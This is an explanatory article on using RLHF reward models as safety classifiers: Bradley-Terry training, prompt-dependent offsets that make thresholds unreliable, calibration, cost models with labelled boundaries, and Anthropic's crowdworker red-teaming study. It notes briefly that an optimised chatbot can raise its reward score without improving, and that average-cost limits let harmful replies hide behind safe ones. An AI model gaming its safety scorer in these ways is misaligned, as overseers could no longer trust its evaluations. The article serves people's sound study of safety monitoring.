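# Reward models as safety classifiers: what their scores mean and how they can be gamed

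## How a reward model is built and used to rate safety

A reward model is a neural network that takes a conversation and a reply to it and returns one number. Developers train it on human comparisons of chatbot replies, so that the replies people preferred get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. Developers first used reward models to help train chatbots. But they asked some of the people comparing replies which of two was more harmful, and researchers have since used the resulting number as a safety rating too.

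In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is called a policy. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws one, so the same question can produce different replies. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same conversation and a human judgement of which is better or less harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns from these comparisons, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores. Some researchers call the reward model a "preference model".

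### From one comparison to a trained scorer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. Reply A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while reply B gives a full, well-organized answer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to explain why annotators ranked every pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. B should rank higher for helpfulness and A for harmlessness. A safety scorer learns from the harmlessness ranking.

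Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, collected people's comparisons of chatbot replies in bulk. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid crowdworkers typed a message, saw two replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour, which is called red teaming, and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply counted as the preferred one in training. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, roughly four per conversation.

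The team mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. The workers could also record how strongly they felt, on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so a reply that was somewhat worse than its rival counts the same as one that was appalling. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, takes its harmlessness feedback from an AI model instead of from people.

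Developers build a reward model from an ordinary language model, which reads text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They usually add a small layer at the end, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This layer takes the numbers that the network has computed at the last token of the reply, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a single score. The network reads the question and the reply together, so the same sentence can score well after one question and badly after another.

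Training needs a rule that connects scores to human choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It supposes that each item in a contest has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of item 1 beating item 2 is its share of the total, p1 / (p1 + p2). If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the scores can take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

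P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a pair in which people preferred reply 1, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r1 − r2).

For the serial-killer question, suppose the half-trained network gives the refusal a score of 1 and the full answer a score of −1. The difference is 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that people will judge the refusal less harmful. People did judge it less harmful, so the loss is −ln(0.88), or about 0.13. The table compares this with other scores the network might have given.

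| Score of the preferred reply | Score of the other reply | Probability given to the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 101 | 99 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

After each batch of pairs, the training program adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The size of the push on a pair's two scores is one minus the probability in the third column, so it is small (0.12) in the first row, where the network already ranks the pair correctly with a wide gap, and large (0.88) in the third, where it ranks the pair backwards. Lambert notes that developers usually run through the data only once, because repeated passes lead the network to overfit, learning the quirks of those particular pairs.

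The network is trained to score one reply above another, not to give any reply a particular score, such as 1 for a refusal. Adding 100 to both scores makes no difference, as the last row of the table shows, so the scale has no built-in zero. After training, though, the network can score a single reply to any conversation, including kinds of text that no worker ever judged.

### Which way the score runs

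Some reward models score harmlessness, where a higher score means a safer reply, and others score harm, where a higher score means a more harmful one. Both scores come from the same formula, and it is easy to confuse them and read a result backwards.

Training on the pairs from Bai and colleagues produces the first kind, a harmlessness scorer. Dai and colleagues built the second kind, which they call a cost model. In their harmlessness data, the "winner" of each pair is the more harmful reply, so the full answer to the serial-killer question should get a higher score than the refusal. They train a separate reward model on helpfulness. Later work, such as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), also pairs a reward function for helpfulness with a cost function for harm. A lower score therefore indicates a safer reply on a cost model but a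 more harmful one on a harmlessness scorer.

Developers train many reward models on a mixture of comparisons about helpfulness, accuracy, style and harm, so a higher score means only that people would probably like the reply better. How much the score has to do with safety depends on the mixture. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness judgements, and vice versa, so their rankings tended to come out reversed. This fits the serial-killer pair, in which the more helpful reply is the dangerous one. A single model trained on both kinds of data did learn to favour help on ordinary questions and polite refusal on harmful ones.

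### What developers do with the number

Reward models were originally used to train a policy, in this case a chatbot. The chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, for simplicity and because earlier work had done so. From it they subtracted a small penalty proportional to how far the policy's probabilities had drifted from where they started (the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions). They set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and suspected that it made almost no difference. Dai and colleagues used two scores, maximising the helpfulness reward while requiring the average cost to stay under a limit. A multiplier sets the weight of the cost and rises when the chatbot's replies become more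 harmful. A policy optimised far enough can raise its score without getting any better.

A developer can also use the reward model to choose among the chatbot's replies without training the chatbot further. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot generates n replies to one prompt and the user sees the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues, who call this rejection sampling, used it during data collection, most often with 16 replies.

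A developer can use the scores to filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring replies and training the chatbot to imitate them. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert recommends generating 10 to 30 or more candidate replies per prompt and compares two ways of choosing among them: keeping the best reply to each prompt, or pooling the replies to all prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones overall. In his toy example of five prompts with four replies each, pooling selects two replies to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Pooling can overrepresent easy prompts in the training data, which matters for safety if the hard prompts are the dangerous ones.

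Evaluators can also use this score to test a finished chatbot. They collect its replies to a fixed list of prompts, score them all, and report the average score or the share of replies that meet some threshold. This method is appealing largely because no human needs to read the replies.

Moderating live text is the least supported use of reward models. The closest thing to a recommendation is in the documentation for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, a free scorer from an open-source chatbot project. It lists three uses: evaluating question-answering models, supplying the reward in RLHF, and detecting potentially toxic replies "via ranking". In the example, a user just out of jail asks for advice about the future. One reply congratulates the user, the other insults them, and a short piece of code checks that the first scores higher. But a moderator of a live conversation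 has only one reply and nothing to rank it against, so it would have to compare the reply's score with a fixed threshold, which the documentation does not provide.

### How a safety classifier differs

A safety classifier is a model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Each training example is one reply with one label. The network outputs a probability p that the reply is unsafe, and its loss is −ln(p) when the label is unsafe and −ln(1 − p) when it is safe. A preference model instead trains on two replies at a time and learns from the gap between their scores. Lambert makes the same distinction between preference models and models that check mathematical answers, which train on single replies labeled correct or incorrect.

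Safety labels and preference pairs record different information when two replies are both safe or both unsafe. Suppose a chatbot offers two recipes for a poison, one vaguer than the other. A labeller can mark both unsafe, but those labels don't show which is worse. A preference pair records that the vaguer recipe is less harmful, but not that both are unsafe. From that pair, the network learns only to raise the vaguer recipe's score relative to the other.

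Dai and colleagues collected both safety labels and rankings. Their annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it fell into none of them. Then they ranked the two replies in each pair. The cost model's loss combines a Bradley-Terry term for the rankings with a term for the labels, which is small when unsafe replies score above 0 and safe replies score below 0. An unsafe reply that scores 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a safe reply with the same score adds 2.13. The same network therefore ranks replies and classifies them, and the labels set the classification boundary at 0.

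*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to the ranking half of the loss because it forces the cost model to give one of two replies a higher cost even when both are harmless. The paper prints two replies labelled safe that the earlier cost model scored 0.80 and 0.70, calling both unsafe. Its own scorer, a language model fine-tuned without the pairwise comparison, gave them 0.05 and 0.35 and called both safe. The objection is sound for a scorer trained on pairs alone. It is weaker against the combined loss, because two replies can have different costs and both fall below the boundary. For example, scores of −3 and −1 would satisfy the ranking and both labels. The two printed examples, which come from a paper proposing a rival scorer, show that the earlier model makes mistakes but not that the ranking caused them.

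### The OPT-350M study

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) is an example of using a reward model to measure other models. It compares four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the base model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one trained with SFT followed by DPO. Here, SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred replies in Anthropic's data, while DPO trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

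Pant measured harmlessness with 50 prompts from the harmlessness part of the Anthropic test data, each containing the word "kill", "murder" or "rape". Another 50 prompts tested helpfulness. Each version answered all 100 prompts in at most 50 tokens, and the OpenAssistant scorer rated the answers.

Pant considered having GPT-4 grade the replies but rejected it because of rate limits, grades that can change from run to run, and dependence on a company's paid service. He calls classifiers and keyword filters brittle, tied to particular domains, and prone to miss subtle or ambiguous harm. A reward model seemed a middle way, with some of a large model's breadth and training aimed at telling preferred replies from the rest. He adds that the one he used was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and that a continuous score lets the evaluator choose where to draw the line. These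 are reasonable grounds for a study run on Google's free-to-start Colab service, but the study doesn't show that a reward model works better than a classifier, because Pant didn't run one on the same replies.

The scorer is also more general than its use for rating safety suggests. OpenAssistant uploaded it in February 2023. Anthropic's comparisons were one of its four training datasets, and the others covered summaries, answers researched on the web, and synthetic instructions. It picked the human-preferred response in 69.25% of held-out Anthropic pairs.

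The reward model's scores in the study ran from about −10 to +3. After looking through samples, Pant classified replies scoring below −3 as harmful and those scoring above −2 as helpful.

| Version | Rated harmless | Rated helpful | Average score on the harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | −3.52 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −3.58 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | −3.68 |

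The combined version beat the others on helpfulness but not on harmlessness, although the paper's abstract states that it beat them on every metric. Plain SFT came first on harmlessness, 48% to 44%. With 50 prompts, that is 24 replies against 22, too small a gap to rank the versions. By average score, the combined version came last, behind even the untrained base model, though all four averages lie within 0.16 points of each other on a scale of about 13 points. By the scorer's measure, the helpfulness gains look real, but the study has no clear result on safety.

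Pant applied the two cut-offs to different sets of prompts, but both use the same scale and the same scorer. Any reply that scores high enough to count as helpful also scores high enough to count as harmless. The scale therefore can't classify a reply as both helpful and harmful, which is what the full answer to the serial-killer question is.

Blank replies had the opposite problem. The base model sometimes returned nothing or irrelevant text, and Pant reports that such replies tended to get very low scores, which distorted some of the base model's results. An empty reply is harmless, but it can still count as harmful with the threshold at −3, because the reward model learned to score what people like in an answer and a blank reply has none of it.

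## What the number means

Training a reward model does not produce cut-offs, so Pant had to choose his own. Adding a constant to both scores in a pair leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and that constant can differ between prompts (a prompt here is everything before the reply). Most of the problems with reading a single score as a safety rating result from this.

### Why training fixes only differences

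Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Now build a second scorer, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two replies to the same prompt,

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The loss depends only on this difference, so the two scorers have the same loss on every preference pair. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that the scorers also pick the same best-of-n reply and get the same accuracy on any test that compares replies to the same prompt. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because c(x) cancels in each one.

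Statisticians have long dealt with a milder version of this problem when fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a chess league. Chains of games connect all the players, so only one constant is left free for the whole league. Statisticians set it by convention, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, which minimises the total variance of the estimates. The training data for a reward model are more like thousands of separate leagues, one per prompt, with no games between them, so each league has its own free constant.

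The 88% applies to a gap of 2 between two replies' scores, so a single score of 2 does not mean an 88% chance that the reply is safe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, concludes that safety gating (blocking or passing text according to a score) needs an added step that converts scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues called their own scores "not directly meaningful" and tested for gender bias by comparing differences between scores. To put several preference models on one chart, they shifted each model's scores so that every model had the same average.

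The size of the gap between two scores reflects how consistently annotators prefer one reply, not how much worse the other is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each human judgement reflects a fixed difference in quality plus random noise from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. The unit of the score is therefore the amount of noise in people's judgements. If two replies are identical except that one contains a mild insult, nearly every annotator will pick the same one, and the gap will be large. If annotators who know no chemistry compare two detailed plans for a mass poisoning, only one of which would work, they may split evenly, and the gap will be close to zero.

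*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two replies, one that beats a reference reply 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would see little difference between the two. Yet their scores differ by about 2.3, more than the gap of 2 between the refusal and the full answer in the serial-killer example.

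### Four replies and no usable threshold

Take two prompts, each with one harmful and one safe reply, and a harmlessness scorer that gives these scores:

| Prompt | Harmful reply | Safe reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | −3 | −1 | 2 |

In both pairs, the safe reply scores 2 points higher than the other. The scorer gives each human choice a probability of 0.88, the loss on each pair is 0.13, and the ranking accuracy is 100%.

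Now suppose a moderator sets a threshold and treats every reply that scores below it as unsafe.

| Threshold | Replies treated as unsafe | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | none | 2 of 4 |
| −2 | harmful reply to B | 3 of 4 |
| 0 | both replies to B | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | both replies to B, harmful reply to A | 3 of 4 |
| 7 | all | 2 of 4 |

No threshold can both catch the harmful reply to A and pass the safe reply to B, because the first requires a threshold above 4 and the second requires one no higher than −1.

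Evaluators often avoid choosing a threshold by measuring how often a safe reply outscores a harmful one when they draw both at random from the whole collection. This is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure for classifiers. Here, the safe reply scores higher in 3 of the 4 possible comparisons. The safe reply to A outscores both harmful replies. The safe reply to B, at −1, outscores the harmful reply to B but scores below the harmful reply to A, at 4.

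The result can be worse with more prompts. Suppose n prompts each have one safe and one harmful reply, the model ranks each pair correctly, and the constants are so far apart that no two prompts' scores overlap. The share of correct comparisons across all prompts is then (n + 1)/(2n), which is 75% for two prompts, 55% for ten and 50.5% for a hundred. Random guessing would get 50%.

Subtracting 7 from both scores on prompt A gives −3 and −1, the same as on prompt B, and a threshold of −2 then classifies all four replies correctly. The subtraction doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't favour the usable scorer over the unusable one.

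### How comparable the scores turn out to be

That argument concerns what the loss permits. A trained reward model is not an arbitrary function, because one network with one set of weights scores every reply to every prompt. It processes "I can't help with that" in much the same way whether the question was about pipe bombs or nerve gas, and will probably give it similar scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that because a single network must score all prompts and replies, existing theory on regression with deep networks does not carry over directly. How comparable scores are across prompts therefore has to be measured.

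Bai and colleagues provide some early evidence for the defender. They scored chatbot replies from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a dataset of a few thousand conversations in which each chatbot reply is labeled harmful or not harmful. They used one reply per conversation, so the comparison was across conversations, and the harmful replies scored significantly lower. Large arbitrary constants would have hidden that difference. But two groups can differ significantly and still overlap a great deal, so the result doesn't show that a threshold would work well.

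Modrzejewski and Radzikowski directly measured whether scores are comparable across prompts, though for helpfulness rather than safety. They split the variation in scores into differences between prompts and differences between replies to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, but practically none of the variation in the human ratings.

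On an older dataset, HelpSteer, people did rate the replies to some prompts higher overall, and the scores partly reflected this. The researchers pooled four replies to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores. The kept replies had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Most of the shortfall came from comparisons across prompts. Better choices about how many replies to keep from each prompt, without reordering any prompt's replies, could have recovered 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts could have recovered only another 0.035 to 0.055. These are upper bounds because they assume the replies are selected using the human ratings themselves, including their noise. Even so, raw scores carry some information across prompts but are much less reliable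 there than within a prompt.

### What calibration studies measure

A predictor is well calibrated if events it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. For reward models, the event is nearly always that people prefer one reply in a pair over the other. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) also uses. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average predicted probability and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages these gaps. If a bin's predictions average 88% and people agreed with 80% of them, that bin's error is 8 percentage points.

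Bai and colleagues compared how often their preference models agreed with crowdworkers at each size of score gap with the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which are closer to safety scorers, also fit well but were slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with their choices a little more often than the gaps implied.

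The team claimed this result only for text like the training data and for the range of scores they had studied. When they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold, partly because two good replies tend to have similar scores. On a separate test, the largest model was confidently wrong about three comparisons. In the worst one, it strongly preferred a fluent but subtly false account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know".

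Later work supports this conclusion. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examined models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model picks the best of four replies. The best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model can rank replies well and still misstate its confidence. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' reactions to chatbots in ordinary use. Its developers used the formula sigmoid(a × gap + b), fitting a and b to people's choices on half the pairs in a benchmark, and measured a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half.

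All these figures describe gaps between scores. If 88% of people preferred the safe reply on each prompt, the scorer in the four-reply example would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores still couldn't be used to sort the replies into safe and unsafe.

### Normalising by prompt

The simplest way to deal with c(x) is to estimate it and take it away. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a chatbot's replies, does this so that it can combine reward models with different scales:

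1. Generate several replies to the prompt and score them all.
2. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of those scores.
3. Subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation.

On prompt A the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the scores 4 and 6 become −0.71 and 0.71. On prompt B, −3 and −1 also become −0.71 and 0.71. A threshold of 0 now separates the lower-scoring reply from the higher-scoring one on both prompts.

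This works because each prompt in the example has one harmful and one safe reply. Two harmful replies, or two safe ones, would also score −0.71 and 0.71. With only two replies, normalising also removes the size of the gap between them, so scores of 5.00 and 5.01 give the same result. A normalised score shows only a reply's position in its group. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which turns comparisons into rewards for software-writing agents, likewise standardises scores within each group of attempts at a task. It also suppresses values near the group's average and gives no reward to a group with a single member. A moderator looking at one live reply has no other replies to compare it with, so a normalised score can't be used there.

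Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a variant that avoids this. They generated twelve extra replies to each prompt with two small chatbots and subtracted the average score of those extras from the score of the reply being rated. The ranking of replies to each prompt stayed the same, but the selection from the pool got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points of helpfulness. The subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the selected replies. The replies it added had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those it removed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two Anthropic chatbots used as judges, also selected worse replies after the subtraction.

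The prompt's average score evidently held real information about which prompts had good replies, and subtracting it removed that information along with the arbitrary part of the average. Harmlessness scores may well have the same problem. If a prompt draws mostly harmful replies, its low average is a warning, and normalising removes that warning. This is a guess, because the experiment covered only helpfulness.

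### Comparing with a reference reply

Wang and colleagues instead subtract the score of a specific reply to the same prompt, which has a clearer meaning. For harmlessness, they use a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". The evaluator subtracts the refusal's score from the score of the reply under test, then applies the sigmoid. Both scores contain c(x), so it cancels. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the probability that people would judge the reply less harmful than the refusal.

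Suppose the refusal scores 5.5 on prompt A and −1.5 on prompt B. On both prompts, the harmful reply scores 1.5 lower than the refusal and the safe reply scores 0.5 higher, which gives probabilities of 0.18 and 0.62. A probability cut-off of 0.5 therefore separates the harmful replies from the safe ones on both prompts.

Wang and colleagues designed this for training chatbots, and for that purpose they take the logarithm:

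u = ln sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference reply's score.

The logarithm flattens the reward for replies that already beat the reference comfortably. If one reply has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance, training on raw scores multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. Helpfulness needs a different reference because a refusal is very easy to beat on helpfulness. The reference for each prompt is therefore the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled replies.

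The same step gives a sensible way to combine helpfulness with harmlessness. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum corresponds to the chance that a reply is good on both counts, if the two judgements are independent. Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each count, and another has a 99% chance on helpfulness but only 45% on harmlessness. Each reply's raw leads over the references add up to about 4.4, so under raw addition the second reply's helpfulness fully makes up for its harm. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first reply and 0.45 for the second, so the first is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both counts.

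The method has two weaknesses for moderation. Every verdict on a prompt depends on the refusal's score, so if the reward model scores the refusal wrongly, all the verdicts shift together. The method also has trouble with innocent questions, because an annotator has no basis for deciding whether a pancake recipe or a refusal to give one is more harmful. The probability should therefore be near 0.5, with ordinary answers falling on both sides of the cut-off. A moderator would have to lower the cut-off, and would need labelled examples to know by how much.

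### Fitting a threshold on labelled replies

With labelled examples, a developer can also set a threshold on the raw score, without using a reference. The developer collects replies to many prompts of the kind the system will receive, has people label each reply safe or unsafe, and scores them all. The developer then chooses a threshold with an acceptable balance of errors, such as one that misses no more than 5% of the unsafe replies, and checks the error rates on replies to prompts not used to choose it. To get a probability of safety instead of a safe/unsafe label, the developer can fit sigmoid(a × score + b) to the human labels, the same curve that *WildReward* fits to gaps.

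Neither procedure changes the order of the scores. In the four-reply example, any threshold still gets at least one reply wrong, and any rising curve assigns the harmful reply to A a higher probability of being safe than the safe reply to B. Labelled data can reveal this problem, but using them to choose a threshold can't fix it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted corrections that give separate weights to a prompt's average score and to a reply's distance from that average. On held-out prompts, these corrections showed no clear improvement over the raw scores.

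A threshold may also fail to carry over to new text. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the replies in half of HelpSteer. The thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, which is tolerable, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Part of the increase may reflect a real difference in quality, because the replies in the two datasets come from different sources. A moderation team using one of those five thresholds would still pass 1.5 to 2 times the share of replies it had planned for.

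Using zero as the cutoff without any fitting is riskier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* trains its cost model with the Bradley-Terry loss on harmfulness preferences, then counts replies with a cost above 0 as harmful. That loss gives 0 no special meaning, so the cutoff needs checking against labels before anyone relies on it.

### A cost model with its boundary at zero

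The remaining option is to use the labels in training. This should help because ratings of single replies determine c(x), which comparisons leave undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show this on a small scale. They trained one version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to match both each prompt's average human rating and the differences between replies, and another to match only the differences. The version trained only on differences ranked replies within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the replies it selected from the pool had ratings 0.118 points lower.

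Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected both safety labels and harmlessness comparisons for *BeaverTails*. They took provocative opening questions from existing red-teaming data, generated several answers to each with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and hired more than 70 annotators. The larger of their two releases holds 333,963 safety labels, covering 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, and 361,903 harmlessness comparisons. Each label applies to the question and answer together, so a hostile question with a responsible answer counts as safe. The harmlessness rankings always place safe answers above unsafe ones, so they don't contradict the labels. Annotators agreed on about 82% of the safety labels but only 61% of the harmlessness comparisons.

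The cost model of Dai and colleagues learns from both. In each pair, let w be the more harmful reply and l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a reply with a harmful label and −1 for a reply with a harmless label. The loss for the cost model C is

loss = −ln sigmoid(C(w) − C(l)) − ln sigmoid(s_w × C(w)) − ln sigmoid(s_l × C(l)),

averaged over all pairs. *BeaverTails* uses the same ingredients but averages the label terms over single replies. In the first term c(x) cancels as before. In the other two, each cost stands alone, so c(x) stays.

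The four replies show the effect. Costs run the opposite way to harmlessness scores, so the signs flip.

| Costs of harmful and safe reply | Ranking term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: −4 and −6 | 0.13 | 4.02 + 0.00 | 4.15 |
| Prompt B: 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 + 1.31 | 1.49 |
| Either prompt, shifted to 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 0.31 + 0.31 | 0.75 |

A shift that did not change a plain reward model's loss now cuts the loss on prompt A from 4.15 to 0.75. Training therefore moves the scores for both prompts towards a common scale, with 0 as the boundary.

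Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too. They imagine a reply on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0 on every prompt. Labelling a reply unsafe means judging it more harmful than this imaginary one, and the Bradley-Terry probability of that judgement is sigmoid(C − 0), the quantity in the loss. The imaginary reply serves as a baseline, like Wang and colleagues' refusal, but nobody has to write it.

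On held-out data, the *BeaverTails* cost model put 95.62% of replies on the correct side of 0 and ranked 74.37% of pairs correctly. Over the three training rounds of Safe RLHF, ranking accuracy stayed between 74% and 76%, while accuracy on the safety labels fell from 95.62% to about 85%. The data in later rounds was probably harder to classify, because it included replies from chatbots that had already had safety training and new prompts that researchers wrote to defeat those chatbots.

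The loss that Dai and colleagues print has one ranking term and two label terms for every pair of replies. Six replies to one prompt carry only 6 labels but form 15 pairs, so they contribute 15 ranking terms and 30 label terms. The loss therefore does not have the imbalance that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects to, in which comparisons outweigh labels. The ranking term can still pull a cost away from where the label alone would put it, so sigmoid(C) is not exactly the probability that a person would call the reply unsafe.

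The comparisons add something that labels lack. Ji and colleagues trained one chatbot against the *BeaverTails* cost model and others against a set of 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 then compared each chatbot with the original Alpaca-7B. It judged the chatbot trained against the cost model more harmless 82.57% of the time, compared with 64.50% for the one that used the highest of the 14 probabilities as its cost and 59.07% for the one that used their average. This is evidence about which signal works better for training, and a classifier might still be better for sorting finished replies.

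An average score can hide harmful replies even when zero separates safe replies from harmful ones. Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a chatbot's replies, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that such a limit allows "safety compensation", in which very safe replies offset harmful ones. Two replies with costs of −6 and 4 average −1, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second reply is harmful. An evaluator who reports only a chatbot's average harmlessness score can hide harmful replies in the same way.

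### Severity

Labels determine where 0 lies, but not how far above 0 a harmful reply should score. A crude insult that every annotator flags could score higher than a veiled answer about something far more dangerous.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives severity its own label. In its dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, people and an AI system together sorted the unsafe pairs into three levels. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, may hurt individuals badly or affect groups to a limited extent, and requires government or professional intervention. Severe harm often targets groups, does widespread and lasting damage, and takes national or international resources to repair.

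The team trained a moderation model on these labels. It reached 85% accuracy at assigning severity, but its recall was uneven: it recognised 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. This model is separate from the team's cost model, whose loss has no term for severity. (The paper prints that loss with the label terms alone, although its text describes adding them to the pairwise loss, as Dai and colleagues do.)

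Some evidence suggests that a cost model picks up severity anyway. *PKU-SafeRLHF* compared cost scores with annotators' safety grades for replies, where lower grades meant less safe and grades of 3 or lower meant unsafe. The costs followed the grades, and a cost of 0 fell between grades 3 and 4, as it should. However, only a smoothed average matches the grades, and individual replies scatter around it. A developer who wants to handle severe harm differently from minor harm therefore has better grounds for using the severity labels directly, even though the moderation model missed about a third of the severe cases.

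## Scoring a conversation of several turns

A reward model scores one reply at a time, so giving a whole conversation a single safety rating requires combining the scores of its replies. The method goes back to Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, who scored every chatbot turn in tens of thousands of hostile conversations and kept the lowest score from each conversation (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022).

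### The red-teaming study

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's chatbots to say something obnoxious, offensive or harmful. Each attempt was one conversation, and the worker wrote a short description of the plan before starting it. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, as in the harmlessness task that Bai and colleagues describe. The instructions asked for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

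Showing two replies gave the attacker two chances per turn to get a bad one. Because the attacker kept the worse reply each time, the recorded conversations were somewhat worse than those an ordinary user would have had with the same chatbot.

Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. They doubted that some workers could tell whether instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine would work. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few of them used a template to ask for an insulting word for one group after another. A few dozen people and the topics they thought to raise therefore probably had a large influence on what the scorer rates as harmful.

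The workers attacked four kinds of chatbot without knowing which kind they had. Each kind came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (learned weights):

- a plain language model that had seen one example conversation;
- a prompted model that had seen 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 replies with the prompted model and showed the worker the two that the scorer rated least harmful;
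- an RLHF model, trained with the same scorer.

The team trained the scorer on the choices workers made while attacking the largest prompted model, which is why that model received 17,739 of the attacks. They call the scorer a harmlessness preference model, but according to a footnote, they also trained it on comparisons of helpfulness.

### Minimum and mean

The team scored each of the chatbot's replies separately, giving the scorer the reply and everything that came before it in the conversation. A conversation of N turns therefore had N scores, and the team used either their minimum or their mean as the score for the whole conversation.

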